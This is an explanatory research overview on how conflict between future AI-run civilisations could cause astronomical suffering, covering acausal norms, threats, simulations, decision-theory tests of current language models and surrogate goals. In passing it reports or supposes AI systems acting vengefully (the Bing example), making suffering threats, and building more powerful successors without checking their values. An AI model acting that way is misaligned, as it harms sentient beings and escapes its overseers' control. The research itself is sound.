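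An agent that sabotages rivals in training may harm them only as a way to win, in which case it would stop once harm no longer helped. In a model from Redwood Research, training strengthens the patterns of thought that lead to high-scoring behaviour, and each pattern favours actions expected to produce a particular result. A pattern that favours harming rivals and one that favours ranking highly would both succeed in this game, so the scores alone don't determine which the agent acquires.

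Punishment can also go wrong when training never tests it. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal for ever. If no agent betrays another during training, none carries out the punishment, so training never selects against its harshness. An agent may later meet a stranger and punish it for ever for breaking a rule the stranger had never heard of.

In a 2025 passage reproduced in the database PromptRiskDB, Hammond and colleagues also suggest that competitive training could select for vengefulness, aggression and risk-seeking, as evolution may have done in humans. But Macé and colleagues say that motives formed early in training might become an AI system's final goals, or might have no predictable effect on them.

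### The case for shared norms

Selection might also favour peaceful civilisations. Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after they invent powerful enough weapons. They expected the survivors to have learned to live with other groups and to treat aliens with the same respect. But a civilisation could also survive because one ruler or AI system had eliminated every rival, and it would then reach other stars without having learned to live with other groups.

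Andrew Critch, a researcher who has proved theorems about cooperation between programs, expects civilisations to reach agreement through reasoning. In 2023 he introduced acausal normalcy, the idea that a civilisation should ask which norms distant civilisations in general would approve of, instead of seeking a deal with one particular distant agent. It can answer with a short argument and avoid simulating them, which could lead to an endless series of simulations within simulations. His main candidate for such a norm is respect for boundaries, because nearly any agent needs a boundary to exist, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's border. On this view, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth.

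*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) develops this into a test. Two people who must meet in Paris, but can't contact each other, will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch imagines a similar game in which members of every successful civilisation must call some behaviour good or bad, and each tries to give the most common answer. That answer is the "Schelling answer".

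Take stealing, which he defines broadly as violating another agent's control of resources in a way that upsets stable expectations. His argument runs as follows:

1. Any group that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay where it put them, so the case against stealing is short and general.
2. It is hard to describe a successful civilisation whose main norm is that stealing is good, because its members would spend so much on guarding against each other.
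3. Intelligent beings can easily notice this difference.
4. Each expects the others to notice it too, which makes "bad" the obvious answer.

Critch applies the same reasoning between civilisations and concludes that it is also bad for one to invade another. He accepts that a civilisation could recognise such norms and still steal, and he warns that AI systems won't necessarily follow them either.

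Short arguments can also mislead us. Suppose 10 per cent of the population would call something good and 20 per cent would call it bad, both for simple reasons, while the other 70 per cent would call it good for a reason too complicated for us to follow. If we considered only the simple reasons, we might wrongly guess that most of the population would call it bad.

A reader's comment on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* objects that asking whether stealing is good or bad combines two questions. If they were asked separately, the common answers might be that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch's reply to this kind of case is that a civilisation with those views already accepts the norm against stealing but applies it too narrowly. But another civilisation's border system is an outsider, so the narrow version of the norm would matter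 most when civilisations meet.

A and B could fully agree that stealing is wrong and still disagree about who owns the region between them. A shared norm against stealing could make stopping at the meeting point a more obvious solution, but agents without contact couldn't use it to choose between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom goes further and suggests that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences prevail across all of existence. It could consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the creators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Its members might share norms because advanced societies develop in similar ways, because they deal with each other directly, or because each predicts what the others will do. Bostrom thinks we would have both moral and practical reasons to follow these norms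 and to build a superintelligence that also follows them.

He allows that the host's members might be in conflict. Even then, they might favour a common norm, as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop the fighting. A well-behaved newcomer could help make peace, though clumsy interference might draw it into the conflict.

A critique published in March 2026 breaks Bostrom's argument into a ladder of five assumptions, each resting on those below it.

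The most basic assumption is that advanced minds are rational in a sense we would recognise. Octopuses are intelligent and have dextrous limbs, but they never developed anything like our technology, which suggests that our kind of reasoning may be unusual. This objection is weaker for aliens we might meet than for aliens in general, since a civilisation can't settle other galaxies without planning well. Such a civilisation could still reason about norms, or about distant agents, quite differently from us.

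At least some civilisations must also be able to coordinate on a large scale. This would be hard for neighbours because messages would be slow and nobody could check promises, while agents without contact could rely only on the similarity of their reasoning. The critique also distinguishes norms from domination, so a rule isn't a norm if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it at almost no loss to itself.

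The third assumption is that these civilisations have stable preferences about the universe as a whole. Some might care only about their own region, merge into their surroundings, or lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe made computing more efficient. Neighbouring civilisations that expand are less likely to be this indifferent, but they could want more territory for themselves without caring what happens elsewhere.

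Fourth, some of the host's preferences must give others a reason to comply. Bostrom compares us to a passenger who shares a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open. The passenger should respect their wishes even if he is strong enough to ignore them. The comparison depends on how many passengers agree. If the host is only a small part of all advanced civilisations, its wishes have less moral weight, though fear of the host could still be a practical reason to obey.

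The final condition is that a superintelligence can discover the norms. Bostrom expects it to do this much better than we could. According to the critique, however, reasoning alone may not reveal whether a host exists, and the AI system might need to observe other civilisations.

If each assumption had, say, a 70 per cent chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17 per cent. But avoiding war requires much less than a cosmic moral order. Two neighbours that can plan and observe a common border might keep the peace without sharing any view of morality.

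The critique suggests a few norms that reflective, cooperative civilisations might still share, including a priority on preventing extreme suffering. Buhler expects nearly the opposite, mainly because he is asking which civilisations would gain the most territory, while the critique is about what cooperative ones would agree on.

### What evidence could favour either view

Astronomers might find traces of the kind of expansion Hanson described in 1998. Because his colonists rush to keep up with the frontier, a region they had crossed could look almost empty despite containing vast unused resources. It should also be short of whatever supports the fastest growth, and might contain debris and exhaust from probes. At some distance, a wall of colonisation should be visible. An empty sky by itself is poor evidence for Hanson's model, because an absence of neighbours would explain it equally well.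 Signs of several old civilisations coexisting would support the case for shared norms, or at least for effective deterrence.

Simulations can test parts of the argument. Hanson cites a 1984 simulation of colonisation in which selection appeared even over fairly short distances. More useful simulations would include civilisations that coordinate internally, defend their territory and make few long journeys, because selection might fail under these conditions.

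Experiments on AI training could show whether competition creates lasting spite. Researchers could select some agents on relative scores and others on absolute scores, then place both in situations where harming others brings no advantage. If only the first group continued to do harm, that would suggest competition does create lasting spite. If neither group did, the agents selected on relative scores would seem to harm others only when it helps them win.

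Evidence for a shared morality is harder to interpret. *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026) includes the claim that neither humans nor language models have yet found a concept of goodness that works far outside ordinary experience. Bostrom doesn't consider humanity's failure to agree strong evidence against later convergence, because technology will profoundly change the conditions in which societies develop. Researchers have begun asking language models about the cosmic host idea, but these models learned from human writing, so their agreement would reveal little about minds that developed elsewhere. Agreement between AI systems that had learned without human text or feedback would be stronger evidence, especially if they followed the norms they agreed on even when breaking them would be to their benefit.

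## How conflict would produce suffering

Conflict causes suffering only if there are minds that can suffer and at least one side has a reason to harm them or to ignore the harm. If two sides made up of machines that felt nothing fought over a border region of lifeless stars, they could destroy half of it and both lose resources they wanted, but nobody would suffer.

Anyone living where the fighting took place could suffer, as civilians do in human wars, but the suffering would reach a cosmic scale only if enormous numbers lived there. Researchers who worry about s-risks therefore pay more attention to suffering that agents would create as a tactic, as a by-product of preparing for conflict, or for its own sake.

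### Threats that an agent carries out

A system that wants something from a rival can threaten to destroy the rival's resources or to create something the rival hates. Suppose the rival cares about suffering, and the threatener could use one unit of its own resources either to destroy 3 units of the rival's or to create suffering that the rival would give up 30 units to prevent. The threatener would do better to threaten suffering. If the rival refused and the threatener carried out the threat, the victims would probably be minds created for the purpose, with no part in the dispute.

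Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, explain why even a few minds designed to suffer as much as possible, whether from sadism or for strategic reasons, could matter a great deal. They expect such minds to suffer much more, for the same resources, than minds that suffer as a by-product of useful work. If the difference were a factor of 100, a civilisation that used 1 per cent of its resources to carry out threats would cause twice as much suffering as one that used half its resources to run miserable workers.

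Faking the suffering might not work, even if it took even fewer resources. A neighbour that could inspect the threatener's territory might discover the fake, and a distant agent that could predict the threatener's policy would also predict that it planned to cheat. Threats might therefore have to be genuine both between neighbours and between agents that never meet. A threatener that thought its target couldn't tell real suffering from fake would have no reason to make anyone suffer.

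### Why concern for suffering attracts threats

An AI system that cares about suffering gives its rivals a reason to threaten to cause suffering. No amount of suffering would change what an indifferent system does, so its rivals would have to threaten something else, such as its supply of starlight.

A threatener is less likely to threaten suffering if it cares about suffering itself. In the earlier example, the threatener gained 10 units if the target complied and lost 2 by punishing a refusal, so it needed more than a one in six chance of compliance for the threat to be worth making. The punishment was worth −30 to the target. If the punishment consisted of suffering, and the threatener cared about suffering half as much as the target did, carrying out the threat would be worth −17 to the threatener. It would then need a chance of compliance above about 63 per cent. Threats of suffering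 are therefore most likely when the target cares a lot about suffering and the threatener hardly at all.

Even so, an indifferent AI system could cause suffering. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, points out that even an AI system whose only goal was to make paperclips would have reason to do science and might experiment on sentient creatures. It would also need many intelligent robots to run its mines and factories, and some of these robots might suffer.

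To compare the two dangers, suppose an indifferent system would cause 10 units of suffering through its ordinary activities. A compassionate system would cause none, but a threat carried out against it would produce 100. The compassionate system would lead to more suffering on average only if the chance of such a threat being carried out were above 10 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures. Reliably refusing threats could lower that chance by discouraging others from making them.

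Training an AI to care about suffering also carries a risk unrelated to conflict. DiGiovanni warns of "near misses", in which an error in training makes a system increase the suffering it was meant to reduce. He cites a case in which OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid outputs people disliked, but a bug made the model maximise them. A system with no goals about suffering would be much less likely to fail this way.

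### Simulations of other civilisations

Efforts to avoid war could also cause suffering. In the earlier border dispute, A and B could reach a deal only if their estimates of A's chance of winning were within 0.3 of each other. If simple models left the estimates 0.4 apart but detailed simulations brought them within 0.1, both sides would have good reason to run the simulations.

Tomasik imagines AI systems simulating huge numbers of possible battles. Some game-playing programs already choose their moves by trying many continuations of the game, but the simulated soldiers in a strategy game are far too simple to feel anything. A simulation detailed enough to predict how a real army or population would behave might contain beings that can feel.

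An AI system's simulations of how its neighbours evolved raise the same problem. As DiGiovanni observes, the detail that makes these simulations useful for planning also makes them more likely to contain sentient animals. Simulating a million planets with histories like Earth's could repeat all the animal suffering in that history a million times.

The system might be able to remove the pain, but this could make the simulation less accurate. A species that had never felt pain might develop different values and make different threats. Even if removing the pain didn't affect the results, the system might not make the effort unless it cared about the simulated animals.

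A method that takes less computation would often be enough. Engineers predict how a gas will behave without following every molecule, and a system might predict a neighbour's demands without recreating the neighbour's ancestors. Oesterheld's example of programs that prove facts about each other shows that prediction does not require running the other side at all. Detailed simulations would be most useful if an important decision depended on accidents of history that no simpler model could capture.

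Agents that will never meet need simulations most, because they can't observe each other or ask questions. But civilisations that expect to meet could also run simulations, perhaps for hundreds of millions of years before contact.

### Workers in an arms race

A civilisation preparing for war would need workers to design weapons, run factories and direct its probes. Many of these workers might be digital. Tomasik suggests that some could be "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that work enough like the pain systems in our brains to count as suffering. His main example is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties.

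DiGiovanni compares this to slavery, in which owners mostly wanted labour and disregarded the suffering it caused. He thinks civilisations would probably design minds that did the same work with little or no suffering by default if this were easy, but that some would decide it wasn't worth the effort if it were hard.

Even a small gain in productivity could decide an arms race. Suppose that using only painless workers made a civilisation grow 1 per cent less in each round of investment. After 100 rounds, it would have only about 37 per cent of the strength of a rival that started at the same strength and used whichever workers were most productive. Without a rival, it would reach the same size a little later.

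Only civilisations that might meet have this military reason to exploit workers, but they could start long before meeting because none would know when a neighbour might arrive. Competition might also change a civilisation's goals. Tomasik mentions Oesterheld's suggestion that possible alien competitors could put pressure on an AI system ruling Earth to build more powerful successors before it could check that they shared its values. A system that cared about its workers might therefore hand control to one that didn't.

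Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more optimistic about digital workers in general. They suggest that evolution may have made animals feel pain more intensely than pleasure, but designers of digital minds would not have to copy this. Even slight concern for the workers could then be enough to give them good lives. But in an arms race, a civilisation might abandon even that concern to keep up.

### Punishment for its own sake

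A vengeful agent aims to cause suffering, so it could not achieve its aim by an easier means that caused none. DiGiovanni notes that the human wish to make wrongdoers suffer appears throughout history and can be stronger towards outsiders, so he doubts that it is merely an accident of human culture. He cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which showed vengeful tendencies in 2023, as an example of an AI system that may have learned this wish from human writing.

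Failed bargaining could lead such an agent to punish its opponent, especially if it mistook a fair offer for extortion. If it won the resulting war against an AI system that couldn't suffer, it might punish the beings that system had protected, or create copies of them to punish. Digital prisoners might never die, so the victor could keep punishing them for as long as it had energy.

Punishment would use resources that the victor could put towards its other goals, so a mildly vengeful system might do little of it. But even a small share of the victor's resources could be a large amount. In the model of expanding civilisations, each ends up with at least 100,000 galaxies. If a civilisation of that size devoted 0.1 per cent of its territory to punishment, it would use 100 galaxies.

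This kind of punishment is easiest to imagine after contact, when a victor can capture its opponents. An agent that could never reach its opponents might simulate them and punish the simulations, but it would have to believe that a simulated mind deserved to suffer for what the original did.

### Whether digital minds can suffer

Most of these possibilities involve digital minds, and theories of consciousness differ on whether such minds could suffer. If they couldn't, simulations and digital workforces would involve no suffering. Vengeful or threatening agents could still harm living creatures, but breeding and keeping these creatures would probably take far more resources than running digital minds.

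Tomasik thinks it moderately likely that intelligent civilisations tend to be conscious, because consciousness seems useful for planning and for modelling oneself. He concedes that he may lack the imagination to picture intelligence without it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider it "not unlikely" that digital minds can be sentient. Neither view is based on a test that could settle the question.

An AI system's beliefs about whether digital minds can suffer could matter as much as the truth. If it wrongly believed that they can, others could threaten it by threatening to make them suffer, even though the minds would feel nothing. If it wrongly believed that they can't, it could unknowingly run workers and simulations that suffer, even if it cared a great deal about suffering.

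If digital minds can suffer, the scale could be enormous, because living things on planets use so little of the available energy. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Suppose a civilisation captured all of the Sun's output and used one millionth of it for minds that suffered as much, per unit of energy received, as life on Earth does. Those minds would suffer over 2,000 times as much in total as life on Earth does today.

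### Humans or aliens in the same space

Staying on Earth would keep humanity's descendants out of wars with aliens, but it would also leave more space to others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that settlement by our descendants would be better than settlement by others. They think the values we would hold after careful reflection depend partly on human culture and the structure of human brains, so our descendants are more likely than aliens to act on those values. Our descendants might also relieve suffering that already exists on other planets, such as that of wild animals, in what the philosopher David Pearce calls a "cosmic rescue mission".

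DiGiovanni disputed both arguments in a 2021 reply. Suppose someone thinks that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it relieved. If alien settlement would be *x* times as bad, and has a probability *p* of happening if humans die out, human settlement is the lesser evil only if:

*x* × *p* > 1

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put *p* at 30 per cent, so alien settlement would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad. DiGiovanni adds that the true threshold is probably higher, because civilisations that started later could reach less of the universe. He finds the evidence about human compassion mixed. People have gradually extended moral concern to strangers and, to some extent, animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms.

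In discussing cosmic rescues, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents would spend 40 times as much on promoting what we would value on reflection as on promoting the opposite. DiGiovanni thinks the highest justifiable ratio is 10 to 1, which he says is low enough to reverse their conclusion. He mainly worries that descendants who wanted to help might do so by spreading life, which would include many lives of extreme suffering.

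Tomasik also doubts that rescues would outweigh the suffering our descendants caused. Nobody has found any alien animals to rescue, and environmentalists might object to interfering with them. Even if every planet within reach were full of suffering animals, a civilisation that captured the energy of those planets' stars could create far more suffering than it relieved.

He nevertheless thinks that humans are probably more compassionate than the average civilisation, partly because parental care and trade have encouraged empathy. But simulations run by our descendants would tend to contain minds more like ours, and so might involve more of what we recognise as suffering. To compare settlement by humans and aliens, he supposes that settlement guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering, and settlement by aliens 1 unit. Human values might not survive evolutionary competition or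 the rise of a misaligned AI, in which case settlement from Earth would also cause 1 unit. If the chance of this is *Q*, settlement from Earth causes on average:

*Q* + 0.5 × (1 − *Q*)

With *Q* at 0.5, the expected suffering if Earth's civilisation settles space is 0.75 units. If it stays at home, the expected suffering is *P* units, where *P* is the chance that aliens take the space instead. Settlement from Earth therefore leads to less expected suffering only if *P* is above 75 per cent, and Tomasik thought a probability that high was hard to defend.

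Of Riché's two later figures for the share of humanity's space that others would take, 84 per cent is above that threshold and 64 per cent is below it. Neither figure applies to a causal agent.

Tomasik's calculation also leaves out suffering from conflict, though he notes that more competitors for the same space could be dangerous. Suppose that meeting aliens would add *c* units wherever they existed. Settlement from Earth would then be better only if:

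*P* > 0.75 / (1 − *c*)

If *c* were 0.2, *P* would have to be about 94 per cent, which is above even the higher estimate. *c* might also depend on how compassionate Earth's AI system was. A system that cared more about suffering would cause less of it by itself, but a ruthless neighbour could gain more by threatening that system.

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché starts by assuming that a civilisation from Earth would be no better or worse than the average one. He found no earlier work that directly compared the two in depth. If he is right, settlement from Earth and settlement by aliens would each cause 1 unit of suffering in Tomasik's model, so settling space from Earth could never reduce suffering. But if aliens would have taken nearly all the space anyway, settlement from Earth would add very little suffering apart from that caused by any conflict.

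Choosing not to settle space might also be evidence that similar civilisations elsewhere would make the same choice. Tomasik considers this a reason not to settle space, but probably a weak one, because he doubts that decisions on different planets are closely linked.

### Published estimates

Few writers give numbers for how much suffering to expect, and the available figures are personal judgements or assumptions in rough calculations.

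| Estimate | Who made it | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent chance that settlement by humans or their descendants causes more suffering than it prevents | Tomasik | Personal judgement after comparing ways it could add or relieve suffering |
| 30 per cent chance that others settle space if humans die out | Brauner and Grosse-Holz | Guess used in a rough calculation |
| 40 times as much spent on what we would value as on the opposite | Brauner and Grosse-Holz | Assumption about future agents' values |
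| At most 10 times as much | DiGiovanni | Judgement that the previous figure is too optimistic |

Tomasik's 70 per cent estimate covers every cause of suffering, including wild animals that settlers might take to other planets. It leaves out happiness and any deals in which people who want to settle space agree to take precautions against suffering. None of the estimates gives the probability that a conflict between AI systems would cause suffering on a cosmic scale.

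DiGiovanni uses another calculation to show why even a tiny probability might matter. A one in a million chance that humanity's descendants would spread wildlife to a million Earth-sized planets, or simulate that much wildlife, would add about as much expected suffering as the wildlife on one more Earth. But the same reasoning could make almost any imagined disaster seem important if it were large enough.

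## How current AI models reason about acausal choices

Any AI system that deals with other civilisations will probably be far more capable than today's language models, but those models could still influence its decision theory. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and an early system might bind its successors to a policy before anyone had settled which decision theory was right. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal survey of models from early 2026, quotes researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who worry that companies might train their systems towards causal decision theory without noticing. They think this would make the systems worse at cooperating, with or without contact.

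The way today's models reason about acausal choices is weak evidence of how a more advanced system would. A model's answers can change between versions or after a short period of training, and a more capable successor could reject the dispositions it inherited. It is also unclear which disposition would be safer. Evidential and updateless agents can cooperate without causal contact, but they can also threaten each other that way, which causal agents have no reason to do.

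### What models say about Newcomb-like problems

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what a predictor expected or what a similar agent will do. The current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes scores on the 407 that test ability, which have correct answers. One might ask what causal decision theory recommends to an agent facing an exact copy of itself, and a model can get this right whether or not it accepts the theory. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitude, such as whether it would leave the visible money in Newcomb's problem. These don't count towards the score because they have no objectively correct answers.

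If a test doesn't separate ability from preference, a model's confusion could look like a preference. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis that adapted the method, collected 5,760 answers and found that models favoured evidential decision theory about 84 per cent of the time. But they scored about 94 per cent on evidential questions and only 49 per cent on causal ones, so some may have favoured the evidential theory because they couldn't follow causal reasoning.

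The main finding in 2024 was that models that scored higher on these questions and on general tests were more likely to take only the closed box. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones follow the same pattern and are less likely to be answering out of confusion. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, answers 98 per cent of the ability questions correctly, compared with 40 per cent for random guessing.

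Redwood's researchers found that more capable models tended to have a stronger preference against causal answers. The correlation was 0.97 among Anthropic's models, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.55 among OpenAI's. The researchers say the decision theory evaluation in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 replicated the general pattern.

Nobody knows why more capable models are less likely to favour causal decision theory. Better reasoners may find the arguments against it more convincing, but more capable models are usually also newer, so changes in training could produce the same correlation. Readers of the Redwood results suggested that Anthropic may train on more text from the forum LessWrong. In a 2013 survey there, about nine times as many people took one box in Newcomb's problem as took both. Other companies' models might pick up the same view if they are trained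 on Claude's answers.

DTBench rarely distinguishes evidential decision theory from functional or updateless decision theory, because the theories usually give the same answer. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 trials. However, that preference doesn't explain most of the departures from evidential decision theory by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. Cooper examined 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with the evidential answer, and judged that functional decision theory also gives the evidential answer on 13 of them.

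Cooper left out another 16 questions because they don't clearly measure the model's attitude. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that an agent will learn to behave more like a causal agent. Opus 4.7 answered no every time. That counts as the causal answer, but someone who rejects causal decision theory could also answer no.

### How consistent the answers are

In informal tests, models also answered Newcomb's problem unanimously. Every model in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (June 2025) took only the closed box, as did all seven in the early 2026 survey. When that survey reduced the amount in the closed box from $1 million to $1,001, just $1 more than the visible $1,000, only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes.

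The survey suggests that models which switched had been calculating expected gains and not following a principle. But at these stakes, evidential reasoning itself recommends switching unless the predictor is almost perfect. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the averages are:

- Closed box only: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 99.95 per cent of the time. Grok 4 calculated the same averages as DeepSeek but still took one box, which neither evidential nor causal decision theory would recommend given those averages. It may have learned that taking one box is the approved answer without learning why.

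The survey also included a medical case like the chewing-gum example, in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. All six models that answered chose to smoke, as functional decision theory recommends. Causal decision theory and some careful versions of evidential decision theory also recommend smoking, so this result is only weak evidence that the models follow functional decision theory.

### How training against copies can change a model's views

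The research note on Kimi tested whether reinforcement learning could make a model favour causal decision theory. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Cooperating took 1 point from the player and gave the copy 2, so each got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected.

In each round, the training method collected 16 answers to the same prompt. It scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, then made the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and four defect. A cooperating answer faces 11 cooperators and four defectors, so it scores (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. A defecting answer faces 12 cooperators and three defectors, so it scores 24/15, or 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely, even though every answer would score 1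 if all 16 cooperated.

After 70 training steps, Kimi's answers about decision theory had changed along with its play. When asked directly, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and two moved the other way. Kimi agreed that cooperating with a copy was irrational in none of 20 trials before training and in 18 afterwards.

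This shows that a model can pick up an abstract view from how it is scored in training, even if nobody intended to teach it. It doesn't show how often this happens in commercial training, which is unlikely to use games that mirror the prisoner's dilemma so directly. One reader pointed out that newer models are moving away from causal decision theory, whereas a strong effect should move them towards it. A researcher who had helped develop the benchmark replied that companies probably don't yet do much training that would have this effect.

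Companies might also prevent the effect for commercial reasons, since they want copies of their models to work well together. They could strengthen cooperation by rewarding a whole team's score. But another reader doubted that this would lead models to cooperate with distant civilisations. A model could learn to do whatever benefits its developer, which would make it work well with its copies but give it no reason to help strangers that no signal can reach. Others expected training for cooperation to push models towards evidential or functional decision theory, because those are the main theories models already know that recommend cooperating with a copy.

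### Constitutions that favour acausal cooperation

The project *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* tested whether written instructions could make models reason more acausally. It began with a constitution (a document describing how an AI system should behave) based on one that Anthropic had published. Language models playing six delegates with different ethical views proposed changes to each clause, and these changes were then combined. One delegate represented the norms of Bostrom's cosmic host. The final versions set the credence a model should give the cosmic host idea at either 10 or 90 per cent.

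The models then faced 30 scenarios, mostly three times each. Language models had written the scenarios, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each scenario, the model chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the cosmic host's norms.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose the cosmic-host answer 18 per cent of the time. With the 90 per cent version, that share rose by 17 points, or about five scenarios out of 30. With the 10 per cent version, it fell by 15 points. The share for Claude Opus 4.6 rose by only 3 points, or about one scenario, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the cosmic-host answer less often than before. Three runs of the same scenario are not independent tests, so small differences like the one for Opus 4.6 could easily be chance.

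The project also gave models 81 attitude questions from the 2024 dataset. With the 90 per cent version, evidential answers rose by 29 points for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 for GPT-5.1. In the scenarios, Opus 4.5 chose the cosmic-host answer only 4 points more often, but chose answers that reduced suffering 15 points more often. A model can therefore give more evidential answers to attitude questions without giving much more weight to what distant civilisations want.

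The models may have reacted to the mentions of aliens rather than the reasoning. To test this, the project used a control constitution that left out aliens, simulations and human welfare. It kept the idea that an agent should choose policies it would want similar agents to follow, and should stick to its commitments. The table shows how much cosmic-host answers rose compared with no constitution. OLMo 3.1 Instruct is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

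| Model | 90 per cent constitution | Control constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 points | 25 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12 points | 26 points |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct | 7 points | 20 points |

The effect therefore did not require any mention of aliens. But the control constitution also lacked a rule, included in the 90 per cent version, that put preventing severe suffering above everything else. Without that rule, models had less reason to reject the cosmic-host answer, which could explain some of the larger increase.

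The rule made a clear difference in one scenario, where following the cosmic host meant letting trillions of simulated beings suffer intensely. Several models that gave the cosmic-host answer without a constitution switched to reducing suffering when given the 90 per cent version. One version of the Chinese model Qwen3 produced the argument that if similar agents everywhere accepted such suffering, they would destroy their basis for cooperating. Another version of Qwen3, which answered without first reasoning at length, kept the cosmic-host answer.

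### Reasoning or matching patterns

Qwen3's argument looks like real reasoning about policies, but other results suggest that models sometimes only match patterns. OLMo 3.1 Instruct chose more cosmic-host answers with the 90 per cent constitution, yet moved towards causal decision theory on the 2024 questions. The OLMo version built for longer reasoning often gave no clear answer to those questions. Gemini's two sets of results are more consistent with each other, but a model that only repeated the constitution's views would also give more evidential answers.

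Gemini 3 Pro Preview also misread its instructions in two discussions with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, claiming that the 10 per cent constitution expressed a much higher credence. The other models quoted the correct text, and in one discussion Gemini accused them of hallucinating. The error did not appear in tests a few weeks later.

A stronger control would give Gemini a constitution of the same length and structure but with incoherent reasoning. If Gemini's answers changed just as much, the content of the argument would not explain the change. Researchers on the project have also begun examining and trying to alter the internal activity of a smaller Qwen model, to find a difference between evidential and causal reasoning. Even clear results would apply only to instructions in a prompt, and models might respond differently if they were trained on the same principles.

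### What the answers imply about threats

We can't infer from a model's preference for evidential answers whether it would make threats or give in to them. Evidential and updateless agents can differ over whether to punish a target that has refused to give in, but DTBench rarely distinguishes between evidential and updateless decision theory, so models with the same score could behave very differently. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol say they prefer functional decision theory, and its supporters would expect them to refuse threats if they acted on it.

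Models may not act on the decision theory they endorse, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones. Early in its training, Kimi K2.6 reversed its position several times on whether to cooperate with a copy. One of its reasons for cooperating was that puzzles like this are often designed to elicit cooperation, which is a guess about the test rather than an argument about copies. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* includes two games, Stag Hunt and Simulation Stakes, meant to test whether a constitution changes how models act towards each other as well as what they say.

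In long conversations about the cosmic host, models recognised some of the dangers. After reading Bostrom's full paper, Gemini 3 Pro Preview described acausal bargaining and detailed simulations as possible routes to blackmail, including threats to make simulated minds suffer. It also discussed his point that easily satisfied AI systems make safer neighbours. In another conversation, it warned that a system trained to expect friendly neighbours might reveal itself to hostile ones and invite an attack. These ideas all appear in human writing, so repeating them doesn't show what a model would do if another agent threatened it.

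Researchers could test this more directly by having models commit to demands before learning their opponents' demands, then counting how often the demands are incompatible. They could repeat the test with threats that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out, and check whether models that endorse functional decision theory refuse to give in more often than other models.

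## What could be done in advance, and how much priority it deserves

People could prepare AI systems for rivals that the systems may never meet. Some proposals try to make threats and failed bargains less harmful when they happen. Others aim to avoid early decisions that would be hard to reverse.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that people give an AI agent so that others threaten it instead of what those people really value. Tobias Baumann described the idea in 2017. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain it with a business owner, Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for him. His rival Alice says she will spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. A surrogate goal would redirect her threat as follows:

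1. Bob picks something that would use up just as much of Alice's money without hurting him, such as burning $100.
2. He makes his agent care as much about stopping her from burning $100 as about stopping the adverts.
3. He lets Alice verify that the agent really has this goal.
4. Alice threatens to burn $100, and the agent is as likely to give in as it was before.
5. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

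In the earlier threat example, the target lost 10 units and the threatener gained 10 if the target complied. If the threatener carried out the punishment, the target lost 30 and the threatener lost 2. A target that complies 60 per cent of the time therefore loses 18 units on average. With a surrogate goal, the target loses 6 on average, and the threatener still gains 5.2. Unlike the benefit of refusing threats, this benefit doesn't depend on how many threateners would make threats anyway.

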